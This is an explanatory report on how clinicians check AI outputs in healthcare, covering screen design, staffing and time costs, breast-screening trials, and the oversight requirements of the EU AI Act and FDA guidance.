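Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth study, guesses that drafts will help substantially once physicians edit less than 30% of the content. A small study of another kind of document suggests that staying below that threshold may not be enough. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-written reports on how well patients with chronic diseases were following their treatment. They changed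 an estimated 8.3% of the text but did not feel that they had saved time.

The screen followed many common design recommendations. Each section of the report sat beside a chart of the relevant data, such as blood pressure readings, and physicians could edit sentences in place. The AI had to state when data were missing rather than guess. A coloured label marked each case as urgent, needing attention or stable. A fixed rule made a case urgent if the patient had missed an essential check, regardless of the other data.

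Physicians rated the result from 1 to 10, with 5 meaning the same as writing the report by hand, which usually takes at least 15 minutes. The average was 4.86 across all the questions and 4.79 for time and effort saved, both close to 5. Individual physicians' averages for time and effort were 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38. These ratings are subjective, so the reviews may have been somewhat faster or slower than they felt.

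Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox": physicians are responsible for the report, so they check all of it however accurate the AI is. That is plausible, but the study had no comparison group with less responsibility. The layout may also have helped less than the researchers suggest. They describe the ratings for finding information as strong, but the average was 5.08, almost the same as for usual practice. Because the reports contained no planted errors, the study can't show whether checking everything caught more mistakes.

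Another option is to hide detail until the clinician asks for it. This shortens the first reading, but the clinicians who most need the detail may not open it. In Zhu's experiment with AICare, senior clinicians examined the underlying data more often than juniors did. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 clinicians for *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* and found that they disliked layered screens. Opening the detail beside the text would avoid some of that problem, and a serious warning should be visible without a click.

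### Links from each statement to its source

A link to the source saves the clinician from searching for the evidence, but they still have to compare it with the AI's claim. The best test of such links is *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, in which Gao, Balu and colleagues at Duke evaluated an AI tool that searches a patient's record and writes an answer. The tool links each claim to the original data and, for notes, displays the relevant passage.

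Twenty clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the record alone, in random order. With Scout, the typical time fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, a 37.6% reduction (95% confidence interval 31.1% to 43.5%). NASA-TLX workload also fell significantly, especially mental demand, effort and time pressure. Senior physicians who didn't know which method had produced each answer scored its accuracy, completeness and relevance out of ten. Scout's answers were no more than half a point worse on any of the three measures.

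With Scout, time and reported effort both fell without a measurable loss of quality, which is rare. But besides providing links, Scout did the searching and the writing, which probably account for much of the saving. To find out what the links contribute, researchers would have to compare Scout with a version that has none. They would also need to plant errors in Scout's answers, since a good final answer may only mean that the AI's answer was already good.

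Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, tested a design in which clicking a sentence in a summary opens the original note beside it, with the matching sentence highlighted. Forty-six clinicians and medical students gave the design an average usability score of 86 out of 100 and said it required less searching than a link to a whole document. The study had no comparison group and didn't measure time or missed errors. Two of its three authors work for a company called Abstractive Health.

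The software highlights the source sentence closest in meaning to each statement and labels the match "verified" if it is close enough. But a close match doesn't prove that the statement is correct. "She takes warfarin" and "she no longer takes warfarin" are similar sentences, and a clinician who trusted the label could miss the difference. The software also shows only one source sentence for each statement, even when the statement draws on several.

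Links can't reveal what a summary leaves out, because an omitted statement has no link. A second program could look for problems, but its alerts would also need checking. At Duke, an AI judge flagged some of Scout's claims as errors, but researchers who reviewed a subset by hand found that the record supported most of the flagged claims. UCSF's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of CITE* describes a trial of software that checks AI-written care plans for safety hazards. The trial will measure how accurately the software flags hazards and how burdensome its alerts are, which are the right outcomes for this kind of tool.

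### Confidence scores and added detail

A confidence score could save effort by showing clinicians where to look hardest. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) examined this with 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, who diagnosed breast ultrasound images. They first worked unaided and then with four displays, always in the same order and with ten images for each. The first display gave only the AI's diagnosis. The second added probabilities, the third also marked the suspected tumour, and the fourth distinguished between areas marked with high and low confidence.

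After each display, participants answered one question about mental demand and one about stress. None of the additions reliably changed mental demand compared with the diagnosis alone. Stress rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale when the display began to mark the tumour (p = 0.015), but the smaller increases with the other two displays were not significant. The researchers made six such comparisons, so one result at that level could easily be due to chance. Participants also saw the displays in a fixed order, so tiredness and practice may have affected their ratings, although tiredness alone would not explain why stress fell with the last display.

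Participants trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer when it showed a confidence score below 90% than when it showed no score. People should respond this way to a useful warning, but the AI is presumably less confident about difficult images, which would take longer anyway. Researchers would have to show the same images with and without the score to separate its effect from that of difficulty.

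According to the paper's abstract, high confidence substantially increased trust and led to overreliance, but in the results the increase in trust was not significant (p = 0.169). Accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower with high confidence and 8.7 points lower with low confidence, yet the paper reports only the smaller difference as significant. This suggests a mistake in the table, so the study is poor evidence that high confidence scores make clinicians over-rely on AI. The clinicians whom Rahdari and colleagues interviewed disliked probabilistic language, so a plain instruction such as "check the left edge" may be more useful to them than "82%".

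### Explanations that can persuade as well as inform

An explanation is meant to help people judge whether the AI is right, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports a large test of this. The details here come from its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

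In the experiment, 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians each assessed 12 photographs of skin. The public had to tell melanoma from harmless moles, while the physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays: the AI's prediction with its confidence, or the same prediction with a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation from a language model. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images for the public and about 9.5 for the physicians.

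Written explanations had the largest effect on the public, for better and for worse. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation improved results by 4.8 points when the AI was right and worsened them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects held at every level of AI accuracy, explanations would help on average if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ 11.3). Explanations could therefore improve a hospital's average results while making the AI's errors harder to catch.

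The physicians' results were different. Unaided, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same figures from the published version. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, writes that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. They did on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with an explanation to 4.4 points better).

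Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience. Part of the reason may be that the physicians' accuracy was already low. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed the AI without lowering their score. Medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong, so expertise probably does offer some protection.

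Written explanations did have one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This matters because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague. The study doesn't show whether explanations made the task more or less tiring. The physicians also saw only photographs, without the history or examination they would normally use to test an explanation. The explanations came from GPT-4V, now an old model, and a newer one might explain its errors even more persuasively.

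An explanation's level of detail may matter less than what it tells the reader to do. In Han's eye-tracking experiment, a card with instructions on what to check led participants to look longer at the X-ray when the AI was wrong. Such a card directs readers to the evidence, which they can neglect when they are given a fluent argument instead.

### Before, after or on request

Showing clinicians the AI's answer immediately saves them the most work but gives them the least chance to form their own view. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order by having half the participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. The other half saw the suggestion first, answered, and then reconsidered their answer with the suggestion hidden.

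Physicians' final accuracy did not differ reliably between seeing the AI's output first and making their own diagnosis first. The difference was 2 percentage points, with an interval from 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. But with written explanations, the share of physicians whom the researchers classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the AI came first. Xu describes this deference as particularly strong in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Xu and colleagues call the finding clear evidence for letting clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

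The evidence is less clear than that, because the researchers classed people as deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. A physician who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the two or three images it got wrong would also count as deferential. Random assignment should spread such physicians evenly between the two orders, so the 19-point difference is still some evidence that the order affects deference, but it depends on very few images per person.

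A clinician who commits to an answer first still does all the original work, so the AI saves almost none of it (w in the sum is close to zero) and adds a second answer to consider. The benefit can also be small. In the earlier experiment on AI output formats, radiologists and residents who had already read the X-ray changed only about 2% of their decisions after seeing the AI's answer. Delaying the AI's answer therefore makes most sense when a missed error would be serious and a first judgement is quick, as when deciding whether a message describes an emergency.

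Showing AI output only on request is a compromise. In the Gommers study, radiologists looked at more of the breast before switching on the AI marks than afterwards. But clinicians who are confidently wrong see no reason to ask for help, and a sepsis alert is of little use if a nurse has to request it.

Making a judgement before consulting the AI doesn't have to be extra work for clinicians, who often have to write a note to a specialist anyway. Rahdari and colleagues asked five clinicians to write such a note on complicated cases and use it as their chatbot prompt, and let seven others use the chatbot freely. The seven mostly looked up facts or sought confirmation, while writing the note led to deeper engagement. The idea is promising but unproven, because the study was small and didn't measure accuracy. Zewe suggests a similar approach in which the clinician proposes a diagnosis and the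 AI then offers other conditions to consider.

### A redesigned screen for draft replies

Suppose a patient like the woman in the Dartmouth example writes that her reflux medicine is making her sick and asks whether to stop taking it. On the old screen, her message appears with a 110-word draft reply about diet and side effects. The doctor reads both, shortens the draft and sends it.

The new screen first shows only the message and four buttons: answer, ask a question, arrange a visit, or urgent. The doctor chooses to ask a question. A draft of about 50 words then opens, asking how long the nausea has lasted and whether the patient could be pregnant. It mentions her medicine and dose, and clicking either opens the prescription beside the draft. Above the draft is the patient's question, "Should I stop taking it?", marked as not yet answered. The doctor adds a sentence about that and sends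 the reply.

| Change | Finding behind it | Result that would show it had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a draft only if the doctor is more likely than not to use it | Most messages in the New York study got no reply, but all got a draft | Inbox time per 100 messages, including unanswered ones, does not fall |
| Have the doctor choose a type of response first | More physicians deferred when the AI came first, as Xu and colleagues found | Doctors miss as many emergencies in messages with falsely reassuring drafts |
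| Keep drafts to about 55 words | Clinicians' real replies averaged 55 words in a test set used by Seegmiller and colleagues | More patients write back because the reply left something out |
| Draft questions as well as advice | Unadapted small models asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, clinicians in 36% of replies | Doctors delete most of the questions |
| Link facts to the record | Staff worked faster and reported less effort with the linked answers tested by Gao and colleagues | Doctors send as many planted wrong doses |
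| List the patient's questions beside the draft | Omissions are hard to identify, according to O´Kane and colleagues | Doctors send as many drafts with planted omissions |
| Leave out written arguments for the draft | Explanations made wrong answers more persuasive to the public | Doctors become worse at judging which of their replies are right |

Some of these findings come from studies of images or record searches rather than messages, so the suggestions in the table are uncertain. The opening choice is the riskiest, because doctors may soon click "answer" out of habit. It also adds a step to every message, and Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues found that extra time before writing cancelled out the time that drafts saved.

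A hospital could measure time in live use by randomly assigning doctors to the old or new screen. It would have to test planted errors in a simulation, where they couldn't reach patients. In Biro's experiment, physicians caught about a third of the planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to one half, the hospital would need about 130 planted errors per screen, or 33 doctors reviewing four each. It would need somewhat more in practice because the same doctor tends to make similar mistakes. If doctors caught more errors with the new screen but took longer, the hospital could repeat the test without the four buttons to see whether they still caught them.

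## Staffing: who does the checking and in what time

A hospital that buys an AI tool has to decide how many staff hours to set aside for checking its outputs, and whose hours they should be. The basic sum is short:

$$\text{change in staff time} = N \times (\bar{t}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{t}_{0})$$

N is the number of outputs, including those that staff read and then discard. The two times are the mean times per case with and without the AI. A negative result means staff save time.

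### The sum for a clinic inbox

Suppose a clinic gets 300 patient messages a day and the AI drafts a reply to each. Staff answer 120 messages and close the other 180 without replying. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

| What staff do with the draft | Messages | Change per message | Change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it | 50 | 60 s less | 50 min less |
| Read it, then write their own reply | 70 | 20 s more | 23 min more |
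| Read it, then close the message | 60 | 15 s more | 15 min more |
| Close the message without reading the draft | 120 | None | None |

The clinic saves about 12 minutes a day, or 2.3 seconds per message. A manager who counted only the drafts that staff used would expect to save 50 minutes a day. If staff also read the 120 drafts they now ignore, the clinic would lose 18 minutes a day.

Estimating the total hours of checking requires the mean time per case, because only the mean multiplied by the number of cases gives the total. *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models* reports a mean of 54 seconds and a median of 44 for physicians who corrected 69 AI-written summaries of eye patients' care. For 1,000 summaries, the mean gives 15.1 hours of work and the median 12.4. The slowest correction took 500 seconds, which was 13% of all the correction time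 in the study. Most studies of draft replies report medians, and Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also left out the longest times, so a hospital that planned from these figures would probably schedule too few hours.

A published mean can be the wrong one for planning staffing if it gives every clinician equal weight. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues averaged each clinician's times and then averaged across clinicians, so a person who sent 20 replies counted as much as one who sent 250. By this method, time per reply in gastroenterology and hepatology rose by 13.5 seconds during the pilot. But ten nurses sent more than two thirds of those replies, and they became 9 seconds faster, while physicians and other senior practitioners became 20 seconds slower. Weighting the groups by their number of replies brings the change to about zero. Across all the Stanford groups, the overall increase was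 not statistically significant, and the same correction cuts it from 11.8 seconds to about 5.5. For a clinic that sends 200 replies a day, that means about 18 extra minutes a day instead of 39.

Some small studies report usable average times. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, which covered 68 orthopaedic visits, documenting a visit took a mean of 81 seconds without AI and 55 seconds when the physician edited an AI note. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* reports that 17 clinicians spent 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit reviewing the record before they had AI summaries and 3 minutes 4 seconds afterwards. At 20 visits a day, the difference is six minutes. The study had no control group, and the clinicians who had been slowest saved the most time, which could partly be regression to the mean.

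Time figures also go out of date. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated draft replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of editing effort, drafts from the record vendor Epic averaged 2.38, while the institution's own drafts averaged 1.46 with GPT-4.1 and 1.41 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The study did not measure editing time, but a gap that large is a good reason for a hospital to time its own tool instead of relying on figures from 2023.

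### Why a few seconds matter in a busy service

When staff are already busy, a small addition to each case can make patients wait much longer, because every delay also holds up the people behind. The simplest model has one clinician, cases that arrive at random, and case times that vary widely around their mean (an exponential distribution). If s is the mean time per case and ρ is occupancy, the share of time the clinician is busy, the average wait before a case begins is:

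$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, s$$

With 9.6 cases an hour at 5 minutes each, the clinician is busy 80% of the time and the average wait is 20 minutes. If checking an AI output adds 37.5 seconds to each case, the clinician is busy 90% of the time and the average wait rises to about 51 minutes. A 12.5% increase in the time per case therefore makes the wait about two and a half times as long. In a quieter service, where the clinician is busy 50% of the time, the same addition would raise the wait from 5 minutes to about 7.

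Saving 37.5 seconds on each case would cut the 20-minute wait to about 10 minutes. If the manager then booked more patients until the clinician was busy 80% of the time again, the wait would rise to 17.5 minutes.

Waits also depend on how much case times vary. Suppose a tool makes most cases quicker but a few very slow, so that the mean stays at 5 minutes while the standard deviation doubles from 5 minutes to 10. At 80% occupancy, the average wait rises from 20 minutes to 50. Real clinics have appointments, colleagues who can help and rules for seeing urgent patients first, so these figures illustrate the pattern but don't predict waits in a particular department.

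### A trial that halved the second look

The best evidence that AI can reduce staffing needs comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with Transpara, the AI program in the mammography eye-tracking study. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more they could switch on marks around suspicious areas at the end of their reading.

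*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| Result | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
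| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, readings fell by 44% and radiologists found 29% more cancers. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may never have harmed the women who had them.

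The trial measured workload by counting readings and consensus meetings, in which two radiologists reassess a difficult case together. The researchers did not report how long each reading took or how demanding it was. A meeting about a difficult case apparently counted the same as two routine readings, because counting it that way gives both totals in the table almost exactly.

The saving in hours is probably still real. Readings with AI would have had to take 79% longer on average to cancel it out. Even if they took 47% longer, as in the German prostate study, total reading time would still fall by 18%.

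Effort may have fallen by less than the number of readings. The readings dropped were second looks at lower-risk scans, which were presumably the easiest. High-risk scans made up 7% of examinations but about 13% of ordinary readings in the AI group, so radiologists met them almost twice as often. They also had to reject many of the program's warnings. Transpara flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the researchers had told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of them and so overruled about 400 warnings.

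The trial could have measured effort with little extra work, because the radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI or without it. A NASA-TLX rating at the end of every session would have given a randomised comparison of effort with and without AI.

### Removing cases and speeding up the review

A department can save hours by reducing the number of readings or the time each one takes. AI does not necessarily make a reading quicker. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on breast imaging, cites an experiment in which AI improved accuracy but hardly changed reading time (146 and 149 seconds).

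Radiologists who speed up still see every scan but may notice less. If AI removes scans from the list instead, radiologists can take their usual time over the rest, but nobody can catch the AI's mistakes among the removed scans. The second problem did not arise in MASAI because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes an earlier study by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues in which leaving the lowest-risk mammograms unread would have cut the workload by 17% and missed 1% of the examinations with cancer. MASAI's control group had about 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, including interval cancers. At that rate, a programme screening 100,000 women would leave 17,000 scans unread, about seven of which would show cancer. If radiologists instead read every scan in 17% less time, and hurrying lowered their sensitivity by one percentage point, they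 would also miss about seven more cancers. Leaving the lowest-risk scans unread would therefore be the safer way to save that time if hurrying lowered sensitivity by more than one point.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the ScreenTrustCAD trial replaced one of the two radiologists with AI and found at least as many cancers, with a detection ratio of 1.04 (interval 1.00 to 1.09). *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that reading work in Denmark fell by 33.5% with AI.

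Hospitals could also send some drafted text without advance review. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* uses the term "human-on-the-loop" for systems that act first, while staff handle exceptions and review selected actions afterwards. This might suit appointment confirmations, but it would be much riskier for a reply about chest pain, because the patient could act on a mistake before anyone reviewed it.

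### Who should check

Nurses are an obvious alternative to physicians for checking draft replies to patient messages. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of staff in nine Colorado clinics, where users took up 12% of 21,323 drafts. Eleven of the 12 nurses said they could reply more quickly, compared with 20 of the 43 physicians and other senior practitioners. Nine nurses said they could handle more messages without forwarding them.

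Nurses also trusted the drafts more. Eight of the 12 thought the drafts carried minimal risk of incorrect information, compared with 12 of the 43 senior clinicians. The nurses may have been right about the drafts they saw, since English and colleagues suggest that physicians receive more complex messages. But the study didn't test whether nurses caught errors, and people who expect few errors may check less carefully.

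Heavy use of drafts does not guarantee a time saving either. At Stanford, primary care pharmacists used 44% of the drafts available to them, more than any other group, yet their replies took 54 seconds longer on average during the pilot. With only eight pharmacists, the increase could easily be due to chance.

Passing work to nurses saves staff time overall only if they finish most of it themselves. Suppose a nurse takes three minutes over a message and a physician takes four. If nurses see every message first and forward more than a quarter, total staff time goes up, although physicians still spend less. *Barriers and Enablers to Asynchronous Secure Messaging Use* covers Ontario clinics that did not have AI drafts. Physicians in dermatology and surgery, where nurses handled most messages, answered fewer than one a month on average. Those in rheumatology, who had no regular nursing help,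 sent 12.6 a month and were more negative about messaging. But the dermatologists complained that nurses forwarded many messages without trying to resolve them.

Pharmacists are a natural choice for checking drug recommendations. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* proposes a separate queue in which pharmacists accept, modify or dismiss each suggestion and record a reason. The reasons would help the hospital find recurring faults, but if each took five seconds to record, 200 decisions a day would add about 17 minutes of work. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* recommends assessing pharmacy capacity before introducing such a tool. It also warns that "human-in-the-loop" can mean anything from quickly acknowledging an alert to making an independent assessment, and these need very different amounts of staff time.

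A dedicated reviewer can spare everyone else from interruptions, as Duke's rapid response nurses do for sepsis alerts, but may know less about the patient than the bedside clinician does. Someone who checks only AI outputs also spends the whole shift looking for errors that may be rare, a task people do badly.

### When to check, and for how long

A doctor who spends two minutes checking each of 20 notes needs 40 minutes a day. If the schedule doesn't include that time, the doctor has to check notes during appointments, over lunch or in the evening. HealthManagement (2026) argues that hospitals should treat checking as an operating cost and include it in job descriptions and workload models. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) proposes putting some of the gains from AI back into staffing. Both are opinion pieces, but the arithmetic above supports their proposals.

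Checking in batches reduces interruptions. If returning to other work takes ten seconds each time, 60 separate checks take up ten minutes a day, while four batches take up 40 seconds. But with a batch every two hours, an output waits an hour on average, which is acceptable for a routine message but dangerous for a sepsis alert. Doctors also check a scribe's notes partly against memory, so leaving 20 notes until the evening makes omissions harder to notice.

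Bainbridge's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display gives some basis for limiting session length, but it may not apply to reading scans or notes, which is more active. A department could set its own limit by comparing how many planted errors reviewers catch early and late in a session.

The evidence for these arrangements varies a great deal:

| Arrangement | Evidence described here |
|---|---|
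| One radiologist instead of two for most mammograms | Large randomised trial |
| AI in place of one of two radiologists | Prospective trial |
| Nurses review draft replies | Surveys and logs from live clinics, without random assignment |
| Dedicated nurses for sepsis alerts | In use at Duke |
| Pharmacist queue with recorded reasons | Proposal |
| Protected time for checking | Proposals to count checking in workload and reinvest in staff |
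| Checking in batches | Inference from studies of interruptions |
| Limits on session length | Inference from older research on monitoring |

### Whether saved time goes to more patients

If a hospital fills saved time with extra appointments, clinicians have more outputs to check and no more time for each. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) estimated that clinicians with scribes had 0.49 more visits a week than they would have had without them (interval 0.17 to 0.81). Time spent in the record outside working hours did not change significantly. None of the five institutions studied required clinicians to see more patients in return for a scribe.

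A clinician who works three eight-hour clinic days a week and spends 13 fewer minutes in the record each day saves about 40 minutes a week. Half an extra 30-minute visit a week would take 15 of those minutes, so extra visits could take up more than a third of the time saved, but probably not all of it.

In the unadjusted figures, weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among clinicians who adopted scribes and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others. The estimated difference of 0.49 visits may therefore reflect a smaller decline more than any effort to fit in extra patients, so the phrase "more visits" may also be misleading.

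Results from single organisations differ. TechTarget reports 0.80 more patient encounters a week among scribe users at UCSF, which was also one of Rotenstein's five sites. Healthcare Innovation's *Providence Continues to Measure Impact of Ambient AI on Its Clinicians* reports that appointments per day at the health system Providence did not change, but clinicians billed for more services. They may have seen more complex patients or recorded the same care more fully. A hospital therefore needs to track the complexity of visits as well as their number.

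### What a hospital should measure

A hospital can start by running the tool silently, logging its outputs without showing them to staff. *Generating Real‐World Evidence* recommends comparing these outputs with what happened to patients or with another reference standard. This gives the tool's local error rate before anyone relies on it. Meanwhile, the hospital can record how staff manage without the tool.

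| Measure | Before the tool | After the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | Each NASA-TLX scale, rated right after the task | The same scales, rated right after checking |
| Logged time | Mean time per case, and work outside hours | The same, including outputs that staff discard |
| Overrides | The tool's local error rate, from silent running | Share of outputs that staff accept, edit, reject or ignore, with reasons for a sample |
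| Errors | Errors in a random sample of finished work, and errors missed on simulated cases | The same audit, and planted errors in simulated cases |
| Demand | Visits, messages and their complexity | The same |

Ratings and logs have to be used together. Most physicians in *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) felt that an AI scribe had cut their documentation time, but HealthManagement writes that they perceived larger reductions than the logs supported.

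A workload survey also needs enough respondents to detect a change. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, eight staff answered the survey after an AI summary tool was introduced. Mental demand averaged 9.3, compared with 11 in the earlier survey, but the difference was not significant. One respondent said that "proofing" had added a step to the work. If individual changes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a hospital needs about 34 people to answer both surveys for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change.

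*NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends that nurse managers track overrides, near misses and signs of alert fatigue. But an override rate alone doesn't measure how well a reviewer catches errors. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and each override 100. The first overrides 80 wrong recommendations and 20 correct ones. The second overrides 10 wrong and 90 correct, which is no better than picking at random. Their override rates are the same, but an audit of 200 accepted recommendations from each would find about four errors for the first reviewer and 20 for the second.

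Hospitals also need to keep measuring after the first weeks. I.M. Matters (2025) describes a study of 66 primary care clinicians who joined an ambient documentation programme. Their after-hours work had risen by 32.1% on day 10 (interval 25.5% to 39.1%), which the article calls an initial increase. A hospital that stopped measuring then might abandon a tool that staff were still learning to use, and one that stopped after a good third month could miss a later decline in checking. Measuring at one, three and six months, and again whenever the vendor changes the model, would help to avoid both mistakes.

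## Whether clinicians can be relied on to catch AI errors under time pressure

A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch AI errors, but none of the main rules on medical AI clearly requires it to. Most call for a clinician who can check the output, on the assumption that the check will work.

### What the rules ask of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

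*Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". A regulator could read "support" as including time, but the article doesn't mention time and leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or requires anyone to measure the share they do catch.

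The Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out of a crowd, before anyone acts on it, except in some policing and border cases. It sets no equivalent procedure for medical AI.

Regulators may find the AI Act's general wording hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses the difficulty of setting clear standards for "effective" oversight. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That context includes crowded clinics, which developers cannot control. Making clinicians aware of the risk may not help much either. In the Australian prescribing experiment, the researchers warned students that alerts could be wrong, but most students still prescribed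 the dangerous medicine when the alerts were wrong.

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They will apply from 2 August 2028 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law from July 2026. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) describes the delay as one of the trade association's key recommendations. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Whether the 2030 deadline covers existing systems in public hospitals may therefore depend on whether those hospitals count as public authorities. The same law weakened a general duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

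The requirements could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make medical device law the primary framework for these products. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants rules on how health institutions document and oversee high-risk devices.

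In January 2026, the US FDA, which regulates medical devices, issued revised, non-binding guidance on decision support software. The guidance interprets a law that exempts software from device regulation if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it. It must also let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation.

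Software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion because the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have enough time for that review. For example, the agency does not plan to enforce device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts. The agency would regulate the same program if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

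The FDA states that automation bias increases when people must act urgently, because they cannot adequately consider other information. This is plausible, but the only source the FDA cites is a 2004 aeronautics conference paper. In a pathology experiment with a ten-second countdown, hurried participants relied slightly more on the AI but did not follow more of its wrong suggestions, though the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

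Clinicians can also be rushed when no decision is urgent, as when a doctor has 60 draft replies to check over lunch. In its examples of exempt software, the FDA assumes that the clinician has sufficient time and training, but its guidance does not require hospitals to provide either. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) adds that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

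Developers may have to run usability tests "in some cases", but the FDA does not generally ask for evidence that clinicians read the supporting information or catch wrong recommendations. Yet the exemption for the most lightly regulated software depends on the clinician's check.

*Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article by Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), reports that the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the EU all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. WHO guidance is not legally binding, so it cannot require a hospital to prove that its reviewers have time or catch errors. The article also points out that many tools escape regulation. Emergency departments often use locally developed risk scores, and the generative AI used in primary care is often a general-purpose product.

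### Why critics doubt that review works

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that putting a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and requires clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention to reliably detect the errors of complex software while looking after patients. In the *Lancet* article *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue that such review often becomes cursory approval because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints.

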